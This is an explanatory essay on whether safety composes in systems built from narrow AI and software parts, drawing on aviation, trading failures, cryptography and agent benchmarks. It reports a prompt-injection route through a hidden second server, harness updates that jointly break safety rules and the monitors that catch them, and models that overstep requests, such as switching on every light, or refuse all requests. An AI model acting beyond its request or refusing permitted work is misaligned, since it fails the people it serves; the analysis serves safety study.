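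A contract helps only if it contains the right assumptions. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, observes that engineers are quite good at predicting how a system will usually behave from the behaviour of its parts, but much worse at predicting properties that must always hold. When such a property fails, investigators generally find that some parts interacted unexpectedly. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole airplanes and engines rather than their separate components.

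Some of these interactions happen through routes that nobody knew existed. An aircraft's autopilot and flight management system used to run on separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data but could not stop the other system from calculating. On modern aircraft they share computers and networks, so engineers use partitioning, which limits each program's access to memory, processing time and communication as if it ran on its own machine. In the hospital, partitioning could ensure that diagnoses reach the prescribing program only through the gate, but it could not show that the gate works.

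Systems of AI agents have many such routes. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a chain in which a user's software trusts one server, which passes requests on to a second server that the user may not know exists. Text that an attacker plants on the second server travels back through the first to the user. Analyzing either server's rules alone would not reveal this route.

Adding a part can also break a guarantee that engineers have already proved. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* points out that two parts may together have some property and lose it when a third is added, even though all three behave correctly. Suppose the hospital adds a program that merges duplicate patient records. The gate reads a record at 10:00 and finds no allergy. At 10:01 the new program correctly adds an allergy from the patient's other record, and at 10:02 the prescribing program orders penicillin. The gate's contract should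 also have included the assumption that the record would not change between the check and the prescription.

Other failures happen along known routes, because one part sends another something it was not designed to handle. Engineers who design parts for general use don't know what those parts will be connected to. Rushby writes that it would take "good fortune or unusual prescience" for the parts' contracts to fit together perfectly. As a partial remedy, Rushby suggests using software to search for missing assumptions early in a design.

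The example is a pair of identical processors that do the same calculation and shut down if a checker finds that their results differ. Engineers already knew that this design fails if both processors make the same mistake. The search found further cases, including one in which both processors work correctly. For example, if they are meant to square 2, a wiring fault might deliver 3 to one processor and –3 to the other. Both return 9, and the checker approves the wrong answer. Comparing the inputs as well as the outputs solves this.

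The search was possible because Rushby could describe the processors in a short formal model. An engineer can do the same for a small rule base. For a large language model, the only certainly correct description may be that it can output anything its interface allows. A narrow interface then has a clear advantage, because the neighbouring parts have fewer possible outputs to guard against. El-Mhamdi and colleagues similarly argue that developers who import complex general-purpose software libraries can build more but may understand less about what their own systems can do and which risks might emerge.

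### Secrets that leak only in combination

Contracts for safety properties do not cover some important things people want from a system, such as secrecy. Security researchers often define secrecy as noninterference, which roughly means that secret activity does not affect what outsiders can observe. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) studied whether connecting secure systems preserves this property. Connecting them does not always preserve it, and a simplified version of a standard example shows why.

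Suppose a hospital's ward program and pharmacy program both handle confidential messages. At the end of each day, each program publishes only whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received was odd or even. Each also sends a random number of dummy messages, so that the total is equally likely to be odd or even whatever else happens. An outsider who sees that the ward's total was even learns nothing about its patients.

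The hospital then connects the two programs, so that each receives everything the other sends. On one day they exchange five messages, and the pharmacy publishes "odd". The ward also publishes "odd", unless it received a sixth message, a confidential one from outside announcing that a famous patient had arrived, in which case it publishes "even". An outsider can tell whether that message arrived by comparing the two published results, because both programs count the same dummy messages, which therefore no longer hide anything.

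Searching the records for a forbidden event could not reveal this leak, because "even" is acceptable to publish. It gives away the secret only because the ward could not have published it that day if the patient had not come. Secrecy depends on comparing what happened with what could have happened, while a safety property concerns a single run.

The leak in this example requires messages to go both ways. If the pharmacy sent its dummy messages somewhere else, those messages would keep the two published results unrelated. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback between the systems. They also gave a method for connecting systems with feedback that preserves noninterference. Feedback is common in assemblies of AI specialists. In Drexler's engineering system, for example, the chat program passes requirements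 to the specialists and receives their results.

Another solution is to require a stricter property of each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. If every part is restrictive, any system made by connecting them is restrictive too. Whether safety carries over therefore depends partly on which property the parts must have.

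### Parts that are usually right

Most of these guarantees are absolute, but many useful parts are only usually right. If a system needs twenty parts to be right, and each is right 99% of the time independently of the others, all twenty are right 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). For the whole system to be right 99% of the time, each part could make only about one error in 2,000 uses.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of two or more. Contracts reduce the work of checking these interactions, because engineers can check each part against its own contract and then check that the contracts fit together. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the idea to tools for AI agents, finds that developers can reuse proofs about individual modules, but they still have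 to check compatibility for each combination.

Guo (2026) proves in *The Deterministic Horizon* that no single test score can diagnose a system that retrieves and processes information in several stages. Testers need at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

The 82% figure also depends on the parts failing independently. If all twenty use the same language model, they may tend to fail on the same cases. This makes it more likely that all twenty are right at once, but makes them worse at catching one another's mistakes. A checker that is a copy of the model it checks might catch none of that model's errors.

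Expert systems that reason with uncertainty have a similar problem inside a single rule base. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) points out that adding a rule can make the existing rules incorrect, even though they still run. This weakens the claim, often made in praise of rule bases, that they are modular because anyone can add a rule without rewriting the others. Rules with a number for their strength, like those in MYCIN, usually have this problem, while a rule that is certain, such as "IF two lines are parallel, THEN they do not meet", stays true whatever anyone adds.

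One of their examples involves three containers: one with equal numbers of black and white balls, one with only white balls, and one with only black balls. Someone picks a container at random, draws a ball and puts it back. If the ball is black, the chance that this is the mixed container is still one in three, as it was before the draw. But if an earlier draw from the same container was white, the black ball proves that it is the mixed one. On MYCIN's scale, the rule "IF the ball is black, THEN it is the mixed container" should have a strength of 0 without the earlier white draw and 1 with it, so no single number is correct for both cases.

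Heckerman and Horvitz argue that very few real subjects are simple enough to avoid this problem. An engineer who merges two medical rule bases therefore cannot assume that their confidence figures still mean what they did before, even if experts had carefully tested both. This is a weakness of MYCIN's way of handling uncertainty, not of written rules in general. Heckerman and Horvitz recommend using diagrams to state explicitly which facts affect one another.

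### Safety as a property of the whole system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, including the people who use it, the organisation that runs it and the procedures they follow. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this view to AI. On this account, calling a piece of software safe means nothing until someone specifies where and how people will use it.

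One of Leveson's main lessons is that reliability and safety are different. The hospital's two original programs were completely reliable, in that they followed their rules without error, but together they could kill a patient. Dobbe's example is facial recognition, which can become more dangerous as it becomes more accurate if its users want to persecute someone. A safe system can also contain unreliable parts. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots get updated measurements and are trained to respond to sudden changes. Rushby similarly argues in *Composition of Critical Properties* that no single component makes an airplane safe, but one can easily make it unsafe.

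Leveson's approach reverses the order of the argument for narrow parts, which starts with safe parts and builds upwards. Leveson and Dobbe want engineers to start with the possible harm in a particular setting, decide what the whole system must do to prevent it, and then work out the requirements for each part.

This is a strong objection to calling parts "safe by construction", but it goes slightly too far if it means that nobody can say anything useful about a part alone. A chess engine cannot write a computer virus in any setting. Knowing this helps engineers work out what could go wrong in a system that contains the engine, but it doesn't establish that the system is safe.

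Dobbe favours narrow systems, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggesting that for many safety-critical uses, people should build less complex models that suit the methods of safety engineering. One reason is what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits comparable to the strength of steel, so developers keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case. Although Dobbe rejects the claim that narrow parts are safe, this argument supports the claim that they are safer than general ones. It rests on decades of experience with other kinds of software, not on a measured comparison of narrow and general AI.

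Contracts address part of Leveson's objection. They require engineers to state what a part needs from its surroundings, which can include human actions, such as a clinician asking about allergies. Engineers can also choose the main guarantee by asking what would harm a patient, as Leveson recommends, and derive the other contracts from it. A useful contract is much easier to write for a narrow part, whose job is small enough to describe exactly, than for a model that might be asked to do anything.

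But the method cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thought to include. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, in *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components*, advises developers to show with enough confidence that they have found and dealt with unsafe interactions, even when every component meets its own requirements. The guidance's section on approaches for demonstrating this reads only "To be determined".

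Contracts also cannot ensure that people behave as assumed, and a new part may change how they behave. Before the hospital installed the gate, clinicians asked every patient about allergies. Once the gate handles most cases, they may ask less often and leave outdated entries uncorrected. The gate's guarantee depends on correct records, so using the gate could gradually make that assumption false even while every program met its contract. To detect this, the hospital would have to keep asking a sample of patients about their allergies and comparing the answers with the records.

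## Composition in practice: assembled systems that failed and that held

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program with one narrow job. The program, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent them to stock exchanges in smaller pieces. It followed fixed rules and learned nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traced the causes back nine years in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013):

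1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they added up to the customer's order.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS. Power Peg now had nothing to make it stop, but nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012, Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. To switch the new code on, engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
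4. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers read the flag and ran the new code correctly. The eighth read the same flag and ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

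Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. Removing the code would have been sensible if it had been at fault.

Knight also missed several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

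Power Peg had been faulty since 2005, so this was not a pure case of safe parts forming an unsafe whole. But the fault was harmless for seven years because no order activated it. The part that set the flag relied on all eight servers interpreting it the same way, which no server guaranteed. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

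### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). The index recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC.

Worries about European debt had unsettled the market that day. A large investor wanted protection against further falls and used a program to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts. These contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total, follow the price of a broad index of American shares. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Such a rule usually keeps a big seller from overwhelming the market, but it relies on heavy trading meaning that there are plenty of buyers.

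High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program responded to the rising volume by selling faster, even though there were few new buyers.

A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can grow without limit. Suppose the program sells 9% of the total trading volume, and other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each changes hands ten times within the minute, they settle at 9,000. At twelve times, sales keep growing, because each contract sold adds twelve trades to the volume, and the program responds by selling 9% of twelve, or 1.08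 more contracts.

Many other firms' programs stopped trading because prices were moving so sharply. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers when they were most needed. The E-Mini stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds.

CME, the exchange, disputed how much blame the selling program deserved. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. This is a fair objection to blaming one seller for the whole crash. But the figures also suggest that the program stayed within its limit, so testing whether it followed its rule would not have revealed the problem.

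### Complex interaction and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives two conditions that together make a system prone to them. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators do not anticipate. The other is tight coupling, where the system has so little spare time or so few alternatives that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

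| | Simple, linear interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can usually replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand why. At Three Mile Island, operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures on its own. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

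Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inescapable in such systems, not because they are common. The flash crash fits this description fairly well, and Knight's loss less well. People at Knight made plain mistakes that a second check could have caught, but tight coupling turned those mistakes into a disaster within 45 minutes. Most accidents are more like Knight's. The encyclopedia entry attributes even Bhopal and Chernobyl to avoidable mistakes, so better parts and better management would still prevent a great deal of harm.

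Perrow concluded that people should abandon, scale back or completely redesign the most dangerous of these systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They agree that backup devices can add dangerous complexity. In 1966, for instance, a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. But they argue that Perrow overlooked other remedies, such as removing a hazard, simplifying a design or loosening the links between its parts.

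Their best example is air traffic control. It divides the sky into sectors, strictly limits how controllers hand an aircraft from one sector to the next, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

Some proposals for safer AI apply the same idea. As in Drexler's scheme, developers would replace one large general model with small modules and reset them between tasks. They would also add delays and checkpoints between modules, so that people or other programs could catch an error before it spread.

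The delays would help with tight coupling, but the modules might make interactions more complex. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply Perrow's theory to AI and argue that decentralising a system loosens its coupling but increases its complexity, while centralising it does the reverse. Slack also costs money and slows the system down. According to the encyclopedia entry, Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. A delay also helps only if somebody uses it to look for the right problem. Knight's first warning email arrived about an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody used that time to find the fault.

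### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

The best recent evidence about AI systems comes from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A harness is the software around a language model that determines what the model receives, what it remembers and what it can do. Some harnesses now update themselves, for example by storing a fact or adding a tool. The researchers tested whether updates that are acceptable on their own can be unsafe together.

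In their simplest example, members of an authorised group may use any bank account on an initially empty list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access, because he needs both group membership and a listed account. Together they let him use the account, though neither was meant to allow that.

The researchers kept the language model the same and paired updates to different parts of the harness, such as its memory and tools. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm. They ran each task four times: with the original harness, with each update alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the first three runs were safe and neither update alone made the system less useful. It counted as a failure if the fourth run broke a safety rule and the run's record showed that the combination was responsible.

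| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Overall, 43 of 1,411 eligible pairs (about 3%) failed. That average is not a good guide to how often real systems would fail, because the benchmarks contain different tasks and the researchers assembled the pairs differently for each. Eleven pairs are also too few for a reliable rate.

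The researchers then tested groups of three updates. Each group has eight possible versions, from no updates to all three, and the researchers kept only groups in which the seven versions with fewer than three updates were safe and useful. Combining all three updates still caused a failure in 15 of 138 groups on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%). A developer who had tested every update and every pair would have approved all 18. Spera's theorem shows that such failures are possible, and these results show that they occur even when nobody sets out to construct one.

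The number of combinations to test grows quickly. If a harness has ten items in each of three parts, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from two or three of them, and adding an eleventh item to one part creates 120 more. Instead of testing every combination, Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks one only when a task is about to use it. The monitor reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each benchmark and had to check only 20–34% of the actions.

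The study used a single model, Qwen3-32B, in simulated settings. It is also better evidence about systems built around a general model than about assemblies of expert systems, because a language model can combine stored text in ways that no rule specifies. But the example with Bob does not depend on a language model. More generally, requests or skills that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

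### Why shared errors defeat redundancy

Using two parts to do the same job, like Rushby's pair of processors, protects against errors only if the two rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each part is wrong once in 10,000 uses. If their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 100 million uses. But if the second part is also wrong in a tenth of the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong once in 100,000 uses, a thousand times as often.

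Different language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. A system that accepted any answer that two models agreed on would let these shared errors through.

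Combining different kinds of components should help, but it is hard to say how much. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that there is no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi. Several perception systems might all have mishandled that scene, since their training probably included nothing like it.

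Similar parts can also spread errors to one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "Strong Coupling" as a risk of connecting AI agents and warns that bad patterns of behaviour can spread faster when agents are too close and too similar.

A system whose parts make different errors can still fail if engineers combine the parts badly. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. But its radar and laser sensors kept changing their classification of the pedestrian, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and the program that combined them switched between sensors. As a result, the car never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path.

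### Components that people can safely reuse

The best counterexample to these failures may be SHA-256, the fingerprint function that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use as an example of modularity. A person who downloads a program can compute its 256-bit fingerprint and compare it with the one the publisher lists. Even a tiny change to the file will almost certainly produce a different fingerprint. The function always gives the same output for the same input, stores nothing between uses, and needs no access to a network or to other files. Programmers can therefore use it in a web browser, a bank or a satellite without knowing much about how it works.

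But SHA-256 is not safe in every arrangement. Suppose a bank wants to confirm that payment instructions are genuine. It puts a secret password in front of each instruction, computes the fingerprint of the two together, and sends the fingerprint with the instruction. An attacker who intercepts both can often add text to the end of the instruction and compute a valid new fingerprint without learning the password, because the original fingerprint contains everything needed to continue the calculation.

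SHA-256 works correctly in this attack, but the bank relied on a property the function was never meant to have. The standard solution, HMAC, applies the function twice in a particular way, and cryptographers have proved it secure under stated assumptions. So even SHA-256, a textbook example of a reusable part, needs a carefully designed connection to the rest of the system.

Avionics, the electronic systems that help control and navigate aircraft, show that much larger assemblies can be extremely reliable too. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, airliner failures that would prevent a safe landing must be so rare that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of that type, which means about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could not show that a system is this reliable. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance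 that it will run that long again without failing is only about even. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Engineers solve this problem by studying how the system works. They identify hazards, write requirements that prevent them, and show that the design and the software meet those requirements. If this makes them 95% confident that the system has no faults, testing without failures can justify about ten times as many hours of use, so 100,000 hours of use requires only about 10,000 hours of testing. If the first year goes well, that experience helps justify the next year, when more aircraft are flying.

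This method requires people to understand the parts, which favours conventional software over large neural networks. It also requires them to keep looking for mistakes. Airlines report incidents, investigators study them, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Even so, the aviation industry does not always find unexpected interactions in time. Bloomfield and Rushby list the 737 MAX crashes among recent failures caused at least partly by such interactions.

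### Simple guards around complex components

For AI parts that nobody can check this thoroughly, Bloomfield and Rushby propose guards, which are simpler programs that prevent a part's errors from causing harm, like the hospital's allergy gate. Suppose an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays over a test range. Conventional navigation software tracks the drone's position, and if the drone approaches the boundary, conventional guidance software takes over and turns it back, so the drone stays over the range however badly the AI flies. Engineers can verify both programs without understanding the AI.

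The arrangement is harder to use for a self-driving car, because the guard needs accurate information about the car's surroundings. If it gets this from the same AI perception system that steers the car, and that system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a route that hits the pedestrian. A guard with its own simple sensors avoids this problem, but it may only be able to brake hard and may do so too often.

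A partial solution is to layer protection, as nuclear power stations do. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly checked system shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the second layer could be another AI system that watches for danger, and the third a simple emergency brake. Engineers would not have to prove that the second layer always worked, because it would only need to make emergency braking rare. The brake would provide the guarantee, but only against hazards it can detect.

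Engineers can also change the task to make a guard possible. An automated shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception to share a road with cyclists, but not to run on its own enclosed track. Because the track limits the bus's surroundings rather than its software's abilities, this approach could make even a general model safer to use.

Guards work best when people can state exactly what must not happen. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, acknowledge that this is difficult for language models that do general office work, such as correspondence or research. No simple program can recognise a misleading letter as easily as navigation software can detect that a drone has reached a boundary. A system with one purpose is easier to protect. For example, developers can block a medical advice system from sending its language model questions about chemical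 weapons, because it never needs to.

### What the successful systems share

Knight's router was narrow and had no goals, and engineers could read its code. The systems that held up better differ from it mainly in how people connected and tested their parts.

The successful systems have fixed interfaces. SHA-256 always returns 256 bits, and air traffic controllers follow a set procedure to hand over aircraft, whereas the same flag at Knight had different meanings on different servers. The successful systems also have stated assumptions. The drone's guard relies on accurate position data, an assumption that engineers can write down and test. The selling program in the flash crash relied on the assumption that heavy trading meant willing buyers, but its rule did not check this.

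Loose coupling gives people or other programs time to correct an error. Aircraft fly far apart for this reason, and even a five-second pause helped end the flash crash. Finally, people test the whole system as well as its parts. Regulators certify complete aircraft, but Knight's reviews never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

These are a few well-known cases, and nobody has measured how much each feature reduces accidents. Some features are also expensive, which is one reason they are more common in aviation than in ordinary software. Narrow parts make the first two features easier to achieve, but whoever assembles the parts still has to add slack and test the whole system.

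## Whether narrow components can do the work of general models

Premise 4 of the argument for narrow parts is that systems assembled from them can do the work people want general models to do. This matters for safety as well as usefulness. If the assembled systems are much worse, companies will buy general models instead, and hardly anyone will benefit from the safety of the narrow parts. If they are just as good, their builders may have put back what the design was supposed to leave out, such as broad knowledge, long-term planning or the power to act without approval.

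Whether narrow components can match a general model also depends heavily on what makes them narrow. A team of large language models that each have one job is narrow only in purpose, so it has a good chance of matching a single large language model. A collection of programs like AlphaFold, which are narrow in ability, has much less chance, but the limits of such programs do more to prevent harm.

### A dilemma for bounded services

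Drexler's 2019 report predicted that a large collection of bounded services could eventually do almost anything. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the idea with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

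Suppose a company wants to use AI to develop a better battery, but without a general model. It connects a program that searches the scientific literature, one that predicts the properties of materials and one that schedules experiments. None of them could do much harm alone. Then an experiment contradicts the literature, and something has to work out whether the measurement, the prediction or the published paper is wrong. A program that could do this would need knowledge of chemistry, laboratory equipment and the aims of the project, so it would be a lot like a general model.

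Ngo argues that many tasks don't divide neatly, and gives writing his essay on Drexler's ideas as an example. He needed an overall impression of those ideas, which he built up from conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas could pass such an impression to a service for writing essays. Many services would also need the same mental abilities, so merging them might be more efficient.

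A general AI might still consist of modules. Ngo objects only to requiring that people design the modules, or at least understand what passes between them, because systems that learn their own internal divisions tend to perform better. But if people don't understand the interfaces between modules, they can't write the contracts that some hope will guarantee safety.

Ngo nevertheless thinks that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one. The dilemma therefore does little to weaken the safety comparison, but it casts doubt on whether people would keep using the safer system once a unified one was available.

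### Why people may prefer systems that act

Armstrong argues that a very capable tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people will turn tools into agents even without such a recommendation, because agents are more profitable and more intelligent than systems that only advise.

The argument about profit concerns the time people take. Suppose an AI system works on a job for 50 minutes and a person then checks it for 10. Removing the check saves a sixth of the time. If a better AI system does its part in one minute, the job takes 11 minutes, and removing the check makes it eleven times as fast. As the AI gets faster, waiting for the person takes up a larger share of the total time.

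The human check may also become less useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. As engines improved, people contributed less, until they mostly prepared openings. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

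The less obvious argument is that choosing its own actions can make a system more intelligent. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another dog, so it will learn faster if it can request more cats. Gwern sees the same advantage in letting a system choose which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to calculate and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, which let it explore positions not in the records, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

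Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, and the extra options that let an agent do better could also let it do more harm.

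Several of these choices are not actions in the sense that matters for safety. A network that focuses on one corner of a photograph affects nothing outside itself. Developers can also let a system act while it learns and then use it only for advice, as a Go player does when studying with an engine that learned from self-play. So the argument about intelligence is strong against tools that never act even in training, but it does not show that a finished system must act in the world. Learning by acting also does not reliably remove blind spots, although Gwern suggests it should. KataGo lost to a simple trick after playing many millions of games against itself.

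The argument about profit is harder to answer because it applies to finished systems and requires only that some customers care more about speed than about having a person check the work.

### What a model gains by learning many subjects

El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation, but they also set out a statistical case for general models. It rests on Stein's paradox, a result about estimating three or more quantities at once.

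Suppose someone measures ten unrelated quantities, such as the weight of a beetle and the brightness of a star. The units are scaled so that each measurement has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of one. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, and the squared errors of these ten estimates add up to 10 on average.

A formula by the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein does better by multiplying every measurement by 1 – 8/S, where S is the sum of the ten squared measurements and 8 is the number of quantities minus two. If S is 20, the multiplier is 0.6, and a measurement of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.2. The average total error is below 10 whatever the true values are, even though the estimate for the beetle now depends partly on the measurement of the star, which seems absurd. The average total error is only 2 if the true values are all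 zero, and about 9.94 if they are all 10.

A learner that uses all the available data can have a lower total error than a group of specialists that each use only their own data. The practical benefit is greatest when the specialists' subjects are related. For example, a program that recommends films learns much more about one viewer if it can also learn from people with similar tastes.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the paradox leaves out the computation required, which may be much greater for the general learner. Scientists, who also have limited time, organise themselves into specialised communities. The paradox also assumes that the data are safe to pool, despite the risks to privacy and security.

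The mathematical guarantee is also limited. It covers only the total error, so a customer who cares only about beetles may get a worse estimate. The improvement in total error can also be tiny, as when all the true values are 10.

The paradox concerns how a system learns, so developers can train a model on broad data and then offer it for one task. They would keep the statistical benefit, but only the model's purpose and interface would be narrow.

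A specialist can also be worth using when a general model is better at every task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the economic theory of comparative advantage, which says that a less effective worker can still help a more effective one by taking on the tasks where its disadvantage is smallest. This applies to AI systems as long as general models are expensive enough that people want to save them for harder jobs.

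### What small models can already do

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, makes cost central to its case for small models. An AI agent may call a language model many times to complete one request, and most of these calls are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. A model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Belcak and colleagues therefore propose that developers record an agent's calls, remove private data, group the calls by task and fine-tune a small model for each group.

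"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates the share of large-model calls that specialised small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs through their screens. These estimates are based on descriptions of what the agents do and were not tested by replacing any models. The remaining calls mostly involve complex planning or unfamiliar errors.

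Later experiments broadly support this division of labour. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 freely available models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 artificial tasks. The table compares GPT-5 with the best of the others, Gemma 4 26B, which can run on a powerful desktop computer.

| Type of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
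| Using one tool | 100% | 98% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing the next step from an earlier result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining several sources that may conflict | 40% | 42% |
| Long plans with lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The tie in the last row is a little misleading, because all of GPT-5's failures at following instructions came from a single task. GPT-5 did better on long plans but still failed nine times out of ten. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the gap in planning may now be wider.

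*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested a working home-automation system that uses language models for five jobs: identifying the type of request a person has made, classifying requests about the home, turning them into commands for devices, planning automations and writing code for them. On the first four, it found no statistically significant difference between the best local model and Claude Sonnet 5, a large model that runs on its developer's servers. On the fifth, writing code, the local model succeeded in 80% of cases and Claude in all of them.

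They then gave the whole system 46 requests, and a person judged the results. Three requests ran into faults unrelated to the models. Of the other 43, the system succeeded on 39 when Claude did everything. It succeeded on the same number when Claude did only the planning and coding, at 28% of the cost. With local models doing everything, it succeeded on 35.

The experiment also revealed a safety problem that didn't show in the average scores. Some test requests named devices that the building didn't have, so the models should have done nothing. One small model sent a command anyway in 87% of these cases. An even smaller one never did, but only because it refused every request, including the reasonable ones. Limiting the models to a list of real devices would not have solved this, because 53 of the 70 mistaken commands were for a real device that nobody had mentioned. The large model made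 a similar mistake in the live system. When someone asked for the living room lights to come on when the door opened, the model switched on every light in the house. The local models correctly replied that there was no door sensor.

All of these small models are general-purpose, so their results are mostly evidence about size, not narrowness. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) tests a real specialist, a model with 3 billion parameters fine-tuned on 1,912 artificial conversations about booking travel, all of which followed a flowchart. It was competitive with a leading general model that worked through the same flowchart. But a general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the conversations, so the specialist was partly a smaller copy of what that model could already do. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which presents a family of small models for using tools, reports that such models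 still have difficulty with very open-ended work and very long inputs.

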